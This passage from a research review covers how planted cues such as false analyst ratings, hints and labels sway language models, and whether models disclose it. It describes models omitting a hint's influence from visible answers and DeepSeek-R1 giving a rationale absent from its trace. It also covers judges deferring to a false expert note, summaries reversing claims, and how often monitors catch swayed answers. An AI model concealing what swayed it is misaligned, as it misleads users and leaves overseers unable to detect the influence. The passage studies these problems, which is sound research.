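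The effect of print order is harder to defend. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depend far more on which report comes last than on who wrote it, although the order is no evidence of where the binder is. This preference for later text is the opposite of the general tendency to favour the first of several texts, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the task.

GPT-5.4 gives little weight to a source's past accuracy, but it responds strongly to where the information came from. Its choices change by 70 points when two reports trace back to separate observations instead of a single one. When Zhang and colleagues add a trusted record that states the answer outright, all eight models in the table are right at least 96% of the time.

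In a further experiment, restating the relevant facts just before the question, without adding new information, raised the effect of the records on Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 26 points across all 500 cases. Also adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. Neither change had an appreciable effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The 27B model had already registered the records but made little use of them, and the wording of the prompt strongly affected how much it used them.

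These cases are much shorter than an analyst report and contain no planted false verdict. They show that leading models of 2026 can recognize information without using it, but not how often this happens with a false rating.

### What a probe can read

Asking a model questions reveals only what it can report. Its reasoning trace may reveal more, including where a cue's influence builds up, but may also leave things out. Researchers can examine the internal states of open models directly.

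A model processes its input in a series of layers. In each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, which is the model's internal state at that position. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a particular piece of information from these numbers. To build one for analyst reports, a researcher would:

1. run the model on several hundred reports without their ratings
2. save the internal state at one position, such as the last token, in one layer
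3. train the classifier to predict the analysts' rating from most of the saved states
4. test it on the reports left out of the training

If the probe predicts the missing ratings well, the internal state contains information about them, whatever the model itself answers.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used probes to study a different judgment, whether a person or an AI system had written a German text. The texts were chat messages, newspaper passages and summaries of textbook chapters. He tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. A "base" model, which has not been post-trained, has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and then, usually, on feedback about its answers.

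The probes separated human from AI texts well, but in their own answers the models often rated human texts as more likely than AI texts to be AI-written. A general tendency to answer "human" could not cause this reversal, since it would affect both kinds of text alike.

On average, post-training made the answers worse at separating human from AI texts. Laubrock measures this separation with a statistic called d′, which is zero for guessing and negative when the ranking is reversed. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34. A model that starts at chance, ranking 50% of pairs of human and AI texts correctly, would rank only about 40% correctly after a drop of that size.

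A successful probe doesn't show that the model reached the right verdict and then gave a different one. Classifiers that used only the words in the texts, with no language model, also told the texts apart. The probe may have relied on similar patterns, which the model had encoded without connecting them to who wrote the text.

Laubrock therefore added a task that is harder to explain in this way. He asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training brought the answers into line with what the probes could read, although in another task it moved them further from the models' internal information.

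Another of his tests used something similar to a planted cue. He added a sentence to the prompt saying that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the collection were written by AI. A reader who trusts this figure should start with odds of 1:4 that a text is by an AI in the first case and 4:1 in the second, a 16-fold difference. The base models changed their odds by less than this, and most of the post-trained models by more. On this task, post-trained models gave too much weight to a plain statement in the prompt and made poor use of the text they were judging. The stated share was relevant information, though, rather than a false verdict on a single text.

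Outsiders cannot read the internal states of the leading commercial models. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four of these models about chat messages that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written. None of the four, including the two that wrote the messages, recognised more than 16% of them as AI-written. But when the models also rated their confidence, Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked an AI message above a human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so it had some information that its answers alone did not show.

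### Swapping internal states

A probe finds information but cannot show whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by changing the internal states and observing the answer. Laubrock's version compares a base model with the same model after the first stage of post-training:

1. Run the first model on a prompt and save its internal states.
2. Run the second model on the same prompt.
3. At one layer, replace the second model's states at chosen positions with the saved ones.
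4. Let the second model finish, and see whether its answer moves toward the first model's answer.

If replacing the states at certain positions makes the second model behave like the first, those states contain what makes the two models differ. Replacing states elsewhere should have little effect.

Laubrock divided the positions into those of the text under judgment and those after it, where the model reads the question and prepares its answer. In the two models where he could trace the change, only the states after the text carried over the difference in behaviour from about the middle layers onward. The training had therefore mainly changed how the models use what they have read when they answer. In one of the two models, the states of the text also contributed in earlier layers, so the training had also somewhat changed how that model took in the text.

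He then trained a base model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news texts. Adding the examples improved the model's answers on the newspaper passages and textbook summaries, but reversed them on the chat messages. The results from probes at the text's positions changed little. A small amount of training can therefore change the verdict a model reaches from the same information, and training on one kind of text can lead to wrong answers on another.

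### Which explanation fits the false rating?

None of these studies examined the internal states of a model while it read a long report with a false rating, so any explanation of the Fin-Bias results is partly a guess.

The strongest models in that study are unlikely to be simply misunderstanding the report. GPT-5 gives the analysts' rating on 87% of reports when the first sentence is missing, so it can usually work out which rating the body supports. To detect the conflict, it would only have to compare that rating with the word SELL.

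But the prompt contains no instruction to make this comparison. The contradictory names suggest that models often don't mention conflicts they weren't asked about, and most of the Fin-Bias models had to give a rating before writing any analysis. Most likely, the stronger models could detect the mismatch if asked but often don't check for it when choosing a rating.

 

Weaker models may miss the conflict. DeepSeek-V2-Lite disagrees with the analysts on 43% of reports in the clean run, so it often has no accurate reading of the body to compare with the first sentence.

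Researchers could test this on the open models in Fin-Bias by training a probe on reports with a randomly chosen rating in the first sentence, and having it predict the rating that the analysts originally gave. The probe would then have to ignore the first sentence and rely on the body. A probe trained only on clean reports would be a poor tool, because it might react to the word SELL itself.

If the probe still reads "neutral" from the altered Oracle report when the model answers "bearish", the model would still represent the evidence in the body, but that evidence would not have determined its answer. If the probe failed on the reports where the model follows the false line but worked on the others, the false line would more likely have disrupted how the model read the report.

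Activation patching could then show how the line affects the answer. The researcher would run the model on the report with HOLD in the first sentence, save the states at that word, and substitute them for the states at SELL in the altered version. If swapping the states in early layers restores a neutral answer but swapping them in later layers does not, the model has already moved the false rating to other positions by those later layers. Repeating the swap at positions in the body and the question would show which ones carry it.

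## Does a model say when a cue has swayed it?

When a cue has swayed a model, the answer that users see usually doesn't mention it. The reasoning trace, which users often cannot see in full, mentions the cue far more often. The most complete evidence comes from Linzmayer and Elhadad, who recorded how often planted cues changed a model's answer, whether the trace and the visible answer mentioned them, and whether a second model could detect their influence.

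### Bare assertions and fabricated evidence

Three models each answered 8,627 questions from MedMisBench in five versions. One version was clean, and the other four each added one sentence after the answer options: a false evidence cue, a true evidence cue, a false answer cue or a true answer cue. The two false cues for each question were matched so that they differed only in content. R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, show their full traces, while GPT-5.4 shows only its answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

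| Model | Chose false option, clean run | With evidence cue | With answer cue | Correct, clean run | With evidence cue | With answer cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 | 47.4 | 19.6 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 42.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 | 78.1 | 65.3 | 44.0 |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the fabricated evidence, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.4. This is surprising because a claim with a reason would normally be more persuasive. The format may partly explain the gap. The added sentence has no heading, so "The correct answer is D." can look like information from whoever set the question, and a model that accepts it may just be cooperating. An evidence cue works only if the model accepts the claim and gives it more weight than the rest of the case. The SELL line in the Oracle report appears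 inside a document with its own authors, so the gap could be smaller for cues like it.

When given a true cue of either kind, every model chose the correct option more than 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 therefore followed true assertions much more often than false ones, which suggests that its own medical knowledge still affected its answers.

The models largely ignored cues that cited a patient. For GPT-5.4, a false answer cue raised the share of false answers by 71 percentage points when it cited an authority such as a clinical guideline, by 53 when it cited nobody, and by only 4 when it cited a patient, as in "The patient states that the correct answer is A." This makes sense, because a patient is unlikely to know the answer to an exam question. Differences between the questions paired with each kind of source may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. About a third of the cues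 cited a patient. Without them, GPT-5.4's average rise under the answer cue would be about 63 points instead of 43.

### What the trace and the answer mention

To measure how often models disclose a false cue, Linzmayer and Elhadad used 1,153 questions on which the cues cite no source and the fabricated evidence is a misreading of a symptom or finding. GPT-4.1 checked each trace and each visible answer separately for any mention of the false cue. Its judgments matched a human reader's on 97 of 100 sampled texts.

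The two open models mentioned the cue in 81% to 98% of their traces. The figures for visible answers were much lower, except for R1-14B with the evidence cue:

| Model | Visible answers that mention the evidence cue | Visible answers that mention the answer cue |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% |

A model can mention a cue without saying that the cue swayed it. An answer counts as a mention even if it brings up the cue only to reject it, or repeats the fabricated fact as if it were the model's own knowledge. The rule for answer cues is stricter because the text has to refer to the assertion itself, not just reach the same conclusion. These different rules account for part of the difference between the two columns.

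The rest probably reflects how each cue works. A model that relies on a false fact usually has to state it to explain its answer, but a model that follows a bare assertion can argue for the same conclusion on other grounds. For example, a model swayed by the SELL line could defend a bearish rating by pointing out that Oracle's shares have risen less than the technology sector, without mentioning the analysts' rating.

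These percentages also include answers in which the model resisted the cue. Based on calculations from the published counts, when the models chose the false option, GPT-5.4 mentioned the cue in 36% of its visible answers, gpt-oss-120b in 38% and R1-14B in 58%.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a similar gap outside medicine. Young gave 12 open models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning trace contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. The share with such words only in the trace ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

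Many answers omit the cue because they are too short to mention it, not because the model is concealing it. Some models, including gpt-oss-120b, often wrote a long trace and then answered with a single letter. Young also detected mentions by searching for keywords, and a few of these, such as "source" and "consistent", occur in ordinary reasoning, so a long trace is more likely than a short answer to contain one by chance.

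In a less defensible case, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetes and urinary catheters with an argument that appeared nowhere in its trace. The model had found support for one option in the trace, but in its visible answer it argued for the hinted one, saying that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine. A user who saw only the answer would find a plausible medical reason for it and no sign of the hint.

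Asking a model afterwards whether a cue swayed it may not help much. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning traces and then asked the models about its influence. Most models rarely acknowledged that influence, even when the text had clearly changed the answer. Qwen3-235B acknowledged plausible insertions about 71% of the time, but extreme ones only 18%.

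### What silence means

Whether a visible answer that doesn't mention a cue is reassuring depends on the cue. The table shows how GPT-5.4's answers divide per 100 questions, calculated from Linzmayer and Elhadad's figures.

| GPT-5.4's visible answer | With evidence cue | With answer cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the cue and gives the false option | 20 | 11 |
| Mentions the cue and gives another option | 28 | 2 |
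| Is silent and gives the false option | 1 | 53 |
| Is silent and gives another option | 51 | 34 |

With the evidence cue, GPT-5.4 chose the false option on 21% of all questions but in only 2% of its silent answers. Silence was therefore a good sign that the model had not used the false fact. With the answer cue, it chose the false option on 64% of all questions and in 61% of its silent answers, so silence revealed almost nothing. (The 64% is higher than the 49% for the full set of questions, mainly because none of these cues cites a patient.)

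The other two models show the same contrast. Under the answer cue, 88% of R1-14B's silent answers and 72% of gpt-oss-120b's gave the false option, compared with 9% and 15% under the evidence cue. Someone who doesn't know whether a document contains a false statement, or what kind, can't tell which rate applies.

### Transplanting a silent trace

Even traces sometimes omit the cue. R1-14B's trace did so in 208 of the 1,779 cases where it chose the false option. The cue may still have shaped the reasoning in these traces, or it may have affected the answer without passing through the reasoning at all. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a test that can show whether the reasoning carries the influence:

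1. Give the model a question with a false cue, and keep a trace that reaches the false option without mentioning the cue.
2. Cut the trace after a chosen sentence.
3. Attach the part before the cut to the same question without the cue.
4. Have the model continue from there many times, and count how often it gives the false option.
5. Repeat with cuts at later points in the trace.

The model's input no longer contains the cue after step 3. If the model now chooses the false option more often than in a clean run, the cue must have influenced it through the text of the trace.

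Macar and colleagues tried this with R1-14B on 40 general exam questions, using hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." As they attached more of the trace, the share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases a series of small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

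Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the test on 40 silent medical traces from the same model, 20 for each kind of cue. They cut each trace every four sentences and sampled 30 new answers at each cut. In the median trace, the false option reached a probability of 50% about 35% of the way through with the evidence cue and 72% of the way through with the answer cue. The fabricated evidence seems to direct the argument from early on, while the bare assertion has its effect closer to the conclusion.

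This timing result is tentative because it rests on 40 selected traces from one small model, with no matched traces from clean runs. A model may commit to an answer late even without a cue, which could explain the later rise under the answer cue.

A reverse test used 40 other silent traces, in which R1-14B had resisted the cue. The researchers attached the start of each trace to the question, with the cue still present. The probability of the false option fell to 50% at 29% of the way through the median trace for evidence cues and at 55% for answer cues. The shift again came earlier for evidence cues, so the difference in timing is less likely to be a quirk of the first 40 traces, but this test also lacked clean traces for comparison.

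### Can a second model catch the swayed answers?

An overseer could have another model check for signs of outside influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave GPT-4.1-mini the question without the cue, along with either the trace or the visible answer. It scored from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. They set the threshold so that 5% of the answers from clean runs would trigger a false alarm.

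One prompt gave only general instructions. The other also listed warning signs, such as a conclusion that goes beyond the reasoning or an appeal to a guideline that isn't in the case. The table gives the share of swayed decisions that the monitor caught.

| Text the monitor read | General instructions | With warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B, trace | 18% | 41% |
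| R1-14B, visible answer | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, visible answer | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, visible answer | 11% | 19% |

The monitor's best result is 78% from a trace and 32% from a visible answer. But with general instructions, it caught no more of R1-14B's swayed decisions from the trace than from the answer.

The monitor gave similar scores to right and wrong answers from clean runs, so it was not simply flagging wrong answers. But its results are probably optimistic, because the researchers drew the warning signs from the same data they tested them on. The monitor was also given the question without the false sentence, which made unsupported claims in the model's reasoning easier to spot, whereas someone checking a model's reading of the altered Oracle report would also see the SELL line.

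A false alarm rate of 5% is also high if swayed decisions are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are swayed. A monitor with the best result would catch 78 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms would be correct. With GPT-5.4's visible answers, that share would be 4%.

### Models that judge other texts

Models that judge texts seldom mention the labels that sway them. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied the label swap described earlier to GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, using invented sources or dates as labels, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. When the first of two factual answers was labelled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time, compared with 42% when the labels were swapped. Neither model mentioned a label in any explanation.

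In their larger study of 2026, Marioriyad and colleagues tested six judges with six kinds of label. The explanations cited the labels 10% of the time on average for factual answers and 2% for short stories. Most of the GPT-4o figures are identical in the two papers, so they count as one piece of evidence. Some results show that mention and influence can come apart in either direction:

| Judge | Label and type of text | Shift in choices | Explanations that mention the label |
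|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date, factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Date, factual answers | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date, factual answers | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education, stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity, factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed its choices. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, which did change its choices. Searching the models' explanations for mentions of these labels would therefore flag Qwen3-235B and miss GPT-4o.

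Here too, the format discouraged the judges from mentioning the cue. The prompt told them to consider correctness and clarity and, as in Fin-Bias, to give their choice before a brief explanation.

Judges that investigate before giving a verdict leave a more revealing record. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models tools to check whether an AI agent had completed a task, then added a false note saying an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

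In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database but still marked the work as failed, deferring to the expert. Another model classified the reversals by comparing each judge's record with and without the note. For the two Claude judges, it found that the judge had stated the right conclusion and then overridden it in 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals. These shares depend on how the classifying model read the records. A reader could notice this kind of deference only by reading the full record, not just the final verdict.

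### Does an unmentioned cue make the reasoning unfaithful?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Many studies count a reasoning trace as unfaithful when a hint changed the answer but the trace does not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object that such a trace may just be incomplete (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025). A short text cannot describe a model's whole computation, so it must leave out some causes of the answer.

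Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Each formula compares the probability of the hinted answer in two conditions:

*direct effect = probability with the hint and the clean trace − probability with no hint and the clean trace*

*indirect effect = probability with no hint and the trace written under the hint − probability with no hint and the clean trace*

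With a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. It was often about as large as the direct effect. Moving the trace to a question without the hint should make no difference if the trace is only a story invented to fit an answer the model had already chosen, so this result counts against that explanation, as do the transplant tests. The direct effect shows that part of the hint's influence can also bypass the trace.

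Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a group of *k* would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, this chance approached 90% with 16 traces. They read the increase as evidence that single traces omit the hint for lack of space. But the chance rises with *k* whenever some traces mention the hint, whatever the reason others omit it. If each trace independently had a 10% chance of mentioning it, a group of 16 would have an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of containing at least one mention.

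Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance of a mention hardly rose for other hints, such as an answer in a metadata tag, and that random mentions should produce similar growth for every hint. However, the chance would also barely rise if the model mentioned those hints at random but very rarely. A user normally sees only one trace anyway, so a mention in another trace the model might have written doesn't help them.

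The method for detecting mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions that the judge model reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Two other tests of faithfulness led to the same conclusions when repeated using only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

Omitting the cue from a trace does not by itself prove that the trace misrepresents the model's reasoning. But a faithful trace that is incomplete can still keep an overseer from seeing why the model gave a wrong answer. For every model and prompt Linzmayer and Elhadad tested, the monitor they used was worse at telling swayed decisions from clean ones when the text did not mention the cue. Researchers may need evidence from inside the model, such as the output of a probe, to detect the cue's influence in those cases.

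## What reduces deference to false cues?

Several remedies weaken a misleading cue, but none works reliably. Deleting a false rating would stop it from swaying the model, but a user rarely knows which ratings are false. Hu and Zhao tried filtering opinions out of their analyst reports and retraining the model, and judged both remedies by how well the models' ratings predicted returns. They did not report agreement with false ratings after either remedy, so their results don't show that deference fell.

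### Deleting the analysts' opinions

To remove the opinions that remain once the rating is gone, Hu and Zhao deleted every sentence containing a strongly subjective word. They took these words from the MPQA Subjectivity Lexicon, which labels several thousand words by how strongly each one signals an opinion. The filter needs no extra calls to a model.

Their filtered version of the Oracle report omits the analysts' relief about the TikTok deal, but also the sentence explaining what Oracle gains from it. It still mentions the Chinese export restrictions that stood in the way of a sale and the criticism of TikTok for following Chinese government policy, so a reader would learn about the obstacles to the deal but not its benefits.

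The filter also removes some plain facts. It cuts two sentences from a five-sentence description of Oracle's business, one about the uses of its software and one about product support. The lexicon may count "support" as an opinion word regardless of context. A false claim in neutral language, such as that Oracle had lost its largest cloud customer, would probably pass the filter.

With the opinions removed, the models' ratings matched later returns on 32.5% (GLM-4-9B) to 37.7% (Yi-1.5-9B) of reports. The four commercial models gained 0.6 to 2.0 points compared with removing only the rating. The seven open models that had scored below 28% without the rating gained 5 to 7 points, but this only returned them to roughly the 33% they had reached with the rating shown. Removing the opinions seems to have eliminated whatever caused their below-chance scores rather than improved their judgment.

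The filter may also have made the models answer "neutral" more often, since it deletes many favourable remarks from mostly favourable reports. Neutral is the most common label, so this alone would raise accuracy. For a model that knows nothing about returns:

*expected accuracy = 30.0% + 9.9% × share of neutral answers*

Yi-1.5-9B could reach its 37.7% accuracy by answering "neutral" on 77% of reports, and GPT-5 could reach its 34.2% by doing so on 42%. The sector results fit this explanation. Yi-1.5-9B and Qwen3-8B, the two most accurate models, both did best on utilities (43.2% and 40.2%). Utility shares tend to move less than others, so more of them should fall in the neutral group. Hu and Zhao do not report how often the models gave each answer, so we can't tell whether this explanation is correct.

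### Retraining on "independent" answers

Retraining leaves the document intact. Hu and Zhao used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training adjusts the model to lower this quantity, called the loss:

*loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer))*

An answer's gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference between the two answers' gains into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. Both gains are zero at the start, so the loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69, and falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

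The prompt in each preference pair is an original report, including the analysts' opinions. A model writes the rejected, "herded" answer by following the analysts' reasoning. To write the preferred, "independent" answer, a model receives the report without the opinions and has to argue for the rating that later returns would have justified, which it is also given.

The preferred answers rely on hindsight. If Oracle's shares had later fallen far behind the market, the preferred answer would have been an argument for selling, even though little in the report supports selling. Training on such answers could teach a model to defend conclusions that the evidence does not justify.

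The training could also teach the model simply to disagree with analysts. Their ratings match the later return on only a third of reports, so the preferred answer contradicts them on the other two thirds. A habit of rejecting the stated rating would help the model resist the SELL line but would hurt its answers when the rating fits the report.

The table compares the three retrained models' scores with their earlier ones. Each figure is the percentage of reports on which the rating matched the return.

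| Model | Rating shown | Rating removed | Opinions filtered | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 33.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

Always answering "neutral" would score 39.9%, which is higher than even the best result. A model with no knowledge of returns would reach 38.2% by answering "neutral" 83% of the time. The preferred answers are neutral more often than the analysts' ratings (40% against 27%), so training may have pushed the models toward "neutral".

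Hu and Zhao do not say whether they tested the models on reports left out of training. If they didn't, some of the improvement could come from memorised outcomes, although the scores are too low to suggest that the models memorised many. It is also unclear which Qwen model they retrained, because they write Qwen2.5-7B in the text and Qwen2-7B in the results.

### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

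In consistency training, the researcher records the model's answer without the cue, then trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is present. This targets deference directly, and the researcher doesn't need to know the correct answer.

Two studies that used similar training had mixed results. Schuster and colleagues combined the training with a prompt about credibility, which removed most of the effect of repeated text but also weakened the model's preference for credible sources.

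Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, studied anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number mentioned just before. They fine-tuned two small models on the models' own unbiased answers and tested them on other questions. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect fell only from 34.7% to 33.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 40.0% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

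Consistency training also preserves any mistakes in the clean answers. If the model is trained to ignore the cue in every example, it may also learn to ignore true ratings and useful corrections. A fair test would therefore use reports the model wasn't trained on, with both true and false ratings.

### Prompts and reasoning

Changing the prompt takes much less work than retraining the model. Yun and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the effect of spin in medical abstracts. The table shows how many points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated a treatment's benefit when the abstract contained spin.

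| Prompt | Spin effect, 30 cancer trials |
|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 |
| Rate it, given the model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract contains spin | 2.59 |
| Rate it, given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Check for spin, then rate it in the same reply | 1.14 |

Having the models check for exaggeration just before rating the treatment worked best. It brought them close to the human experts, whose ratings rose by 0.71 points. It worked better than giving the models the correct verdict, perhaps because they had to look for the exaggeration themselves.

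The results were weaker on the second set of 150 abstracts, where the effect of spin was 1.99 points to begin with. Giving the models the correct verdict reduced it to 1.05, but giving them their own earlier verdicts left it at 2.00. The models were worse at recognising spin in this set, so many of those verdicts were wrong. Checking first still helped, but less than on the cancer trials.

The gap between ratings with and without spin can also shrink because the model becomes more sceptical in general. For the trial of a method for finding precancerous cells, GPT-4o Mini gave a rating of 7 with spin and 3 without it. When the model checked for spin first, those ratings fell to 4 and 2. Low ratings are reasonable for these unsuccessful trials, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same prompt would make models undervalue treatments that work.

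Asking a model to be careful did not help with anchoring. Huang and colleagues wrote 100 estimation questions. In 60 of them, the model had to say whether the answer was above or below a given number, such as 2,500 for the fjords in Norway, and then estimate it. In the other 40, the model read an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result of 114, and then estimated a quantity such as the weight of a pelican. They ran each version 100 times and counted a question as anchored if the effect was both statistically significant and large.

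| Remedy | Anchored questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Anchored questions, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| A prompt to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Useful background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| A standard for judging the question, set before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Setting a standard first looks promising for Llama, but its effect depends on the kind of anchor. On the above-or-below questions, the anchored share fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. With irrelevant numbers, it rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. There were so few questions that a change of a few points may be noise.

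The two reasoning models in the study had the lowest anchored shares, at 22% for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4o, which writes no separate reasoning trace, was only slightly higher at 27%. The reasoning models are also far larger than most of the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In MedMisBench, more reasoning made some models easier to mislead, so reasoning does not reliably protect against false statements.

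### Filtering and scoring sources

When a model reads many documents, another option is to remove the unreliable ones. But Gao and colleagues found that deleting misleading passages from long inputs helped little more than deleting random passages until almost no misleading ones were left.

The proportions help explain this. In the series that began with 80% hard distractors, the researchers had deleted about four fifths of them by the second-to-last step, but the rest still made up 44% of the shortened input. The last few distractors matter most, although they are also the hardest to find.

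Gao and colleagues also shortened the input from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy improved by a similar amount in all three cases. They recommend filtering out misleading passages during the search, even if it then returns fewer useful ones, because they report no effective way to reverse the loss of accuracy afterwards.

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, instead score each source by how well the others corroborate it. Their method works as follows:

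1. Divide the sources at random into two groups.
2. Summarise each group and split the summary into single claims.
3. Have a model record whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address each claim.
4. Score each source on the claims from the other group, so that it cannot influence the claims used to judge it.
5. Drop the sources with low scores and write the final summary from the rest.

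Counting agreements alone would reward sources that support everything, so the score subtracts the agreement expected without any knowledge of the facts:

*score = agreement on the same claim − agreement between answers to different claims*

Suppose half of the claims are true. Two accurate sources agree on every claim, but their answers to different claims match only half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two sources that reject every claim also agree on each one, but their answers to different claims always match too, so they score zero. The method works less well when nearly all the claims are true. If 90% are true, two accurate sources' answers to different claims match 82% of the time, so they score only 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

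Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions, with seven sources per question. Five gave the right answer, one gave a plausible false answer, and one gave a wrong answer and contained a prompt injection. The scoring raised the accuracy of the summaries from 25.1% to 72.3% on one set and from 15.6% to 77.1% on the other. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported raised accuracy to about 38% on both. Ordinary summaries scored so low, even with five correct sources out of seven, that the prompt injections probably caused many of the errors. The gain therefore doesn't show how well the method handles false statements alone.

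The method costs about $0.07 per question, even with a small model. It assumes that the sources are informative on average and that their errors are independent. If the same mistaken diagnosis is copied into several hospital notes, the notes will corroborate one another. The method would not help with a single altered report like the one on Oracle, though a user could apply it to reports on Oracle from several brokerages.

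### When the model overrides the document

More independent models may make the opposite mistake and change what a document says when they should only report it. A summary of the altered Oracle report should state that the report recommends selling, even if the summary adds that the body does not support this.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how often models fail to summarize a document's claim faithfully. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that present a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in each pair are identical except that one's claim agrees with what models generally believe and the other's contradicts it. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if it adds a separate disclaimer.

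All 22 model versions were less faithful to the claims they disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and faithfully reported 66.7% of those claims. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse in larger models, widening the gap for Llama-3.1-70B from 26 to 41 points.

The gap tended to grow most during DPO, the method that Hu and Zhao used to reduce herding. In Tulu-3 70B, an open model with published training stages, it rose from 4 to 31 points. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6% to 47%. Prompts designed to prevent the problem did not solve it. The DPO training pairs in Tulu had a different purpose from Hu and Zhao's, so DPO on analyst reports may not have the same effect. But anyone who trains a model to distrust stated conclusions should also check that it can still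 report them accurately.

The risk is probably smaller for analyst ratings. When asked directly for a summary, the models were mostly faithful on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where they are less likely to strongly favor one answer.

### True statements that mislead

Some misleading documents contain no false statement to remove. A report could truthfully say that Oracle's shares have gained 15% this year while the wider market gained 2%, but omit that the technology sector gained 22%.

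Hu, He and colleagues (2026; not the Hu who wrote Fin-Bias) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that selected true statements led 12 of 14 models to accept unsupported rumours more than 65% of the time. Majority voting across several runs did not solve the problem.

A check for direct support helped more. It tests whether any single statement establishes the claim, without assumptions that link it to other statements, and gives the model the result. It raised four models' accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 points. The check suits narrow claims, such as how many people were in a building, better than investment ratings, which no single sentence can establish.

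### A procedure for a biased document

A user who suspects that a document's conclusion is wrong can have a model judge the document with and without that conclusion. The table gives a procedure and the evidence for each step, though nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Has it been tested? |
|---|---|
| 1. Make a copy without the stated conclusions, such as the rating, target price and summary. | Partly. Hu and Zhao removed the rating, and Kim and Lim masked the target price. |
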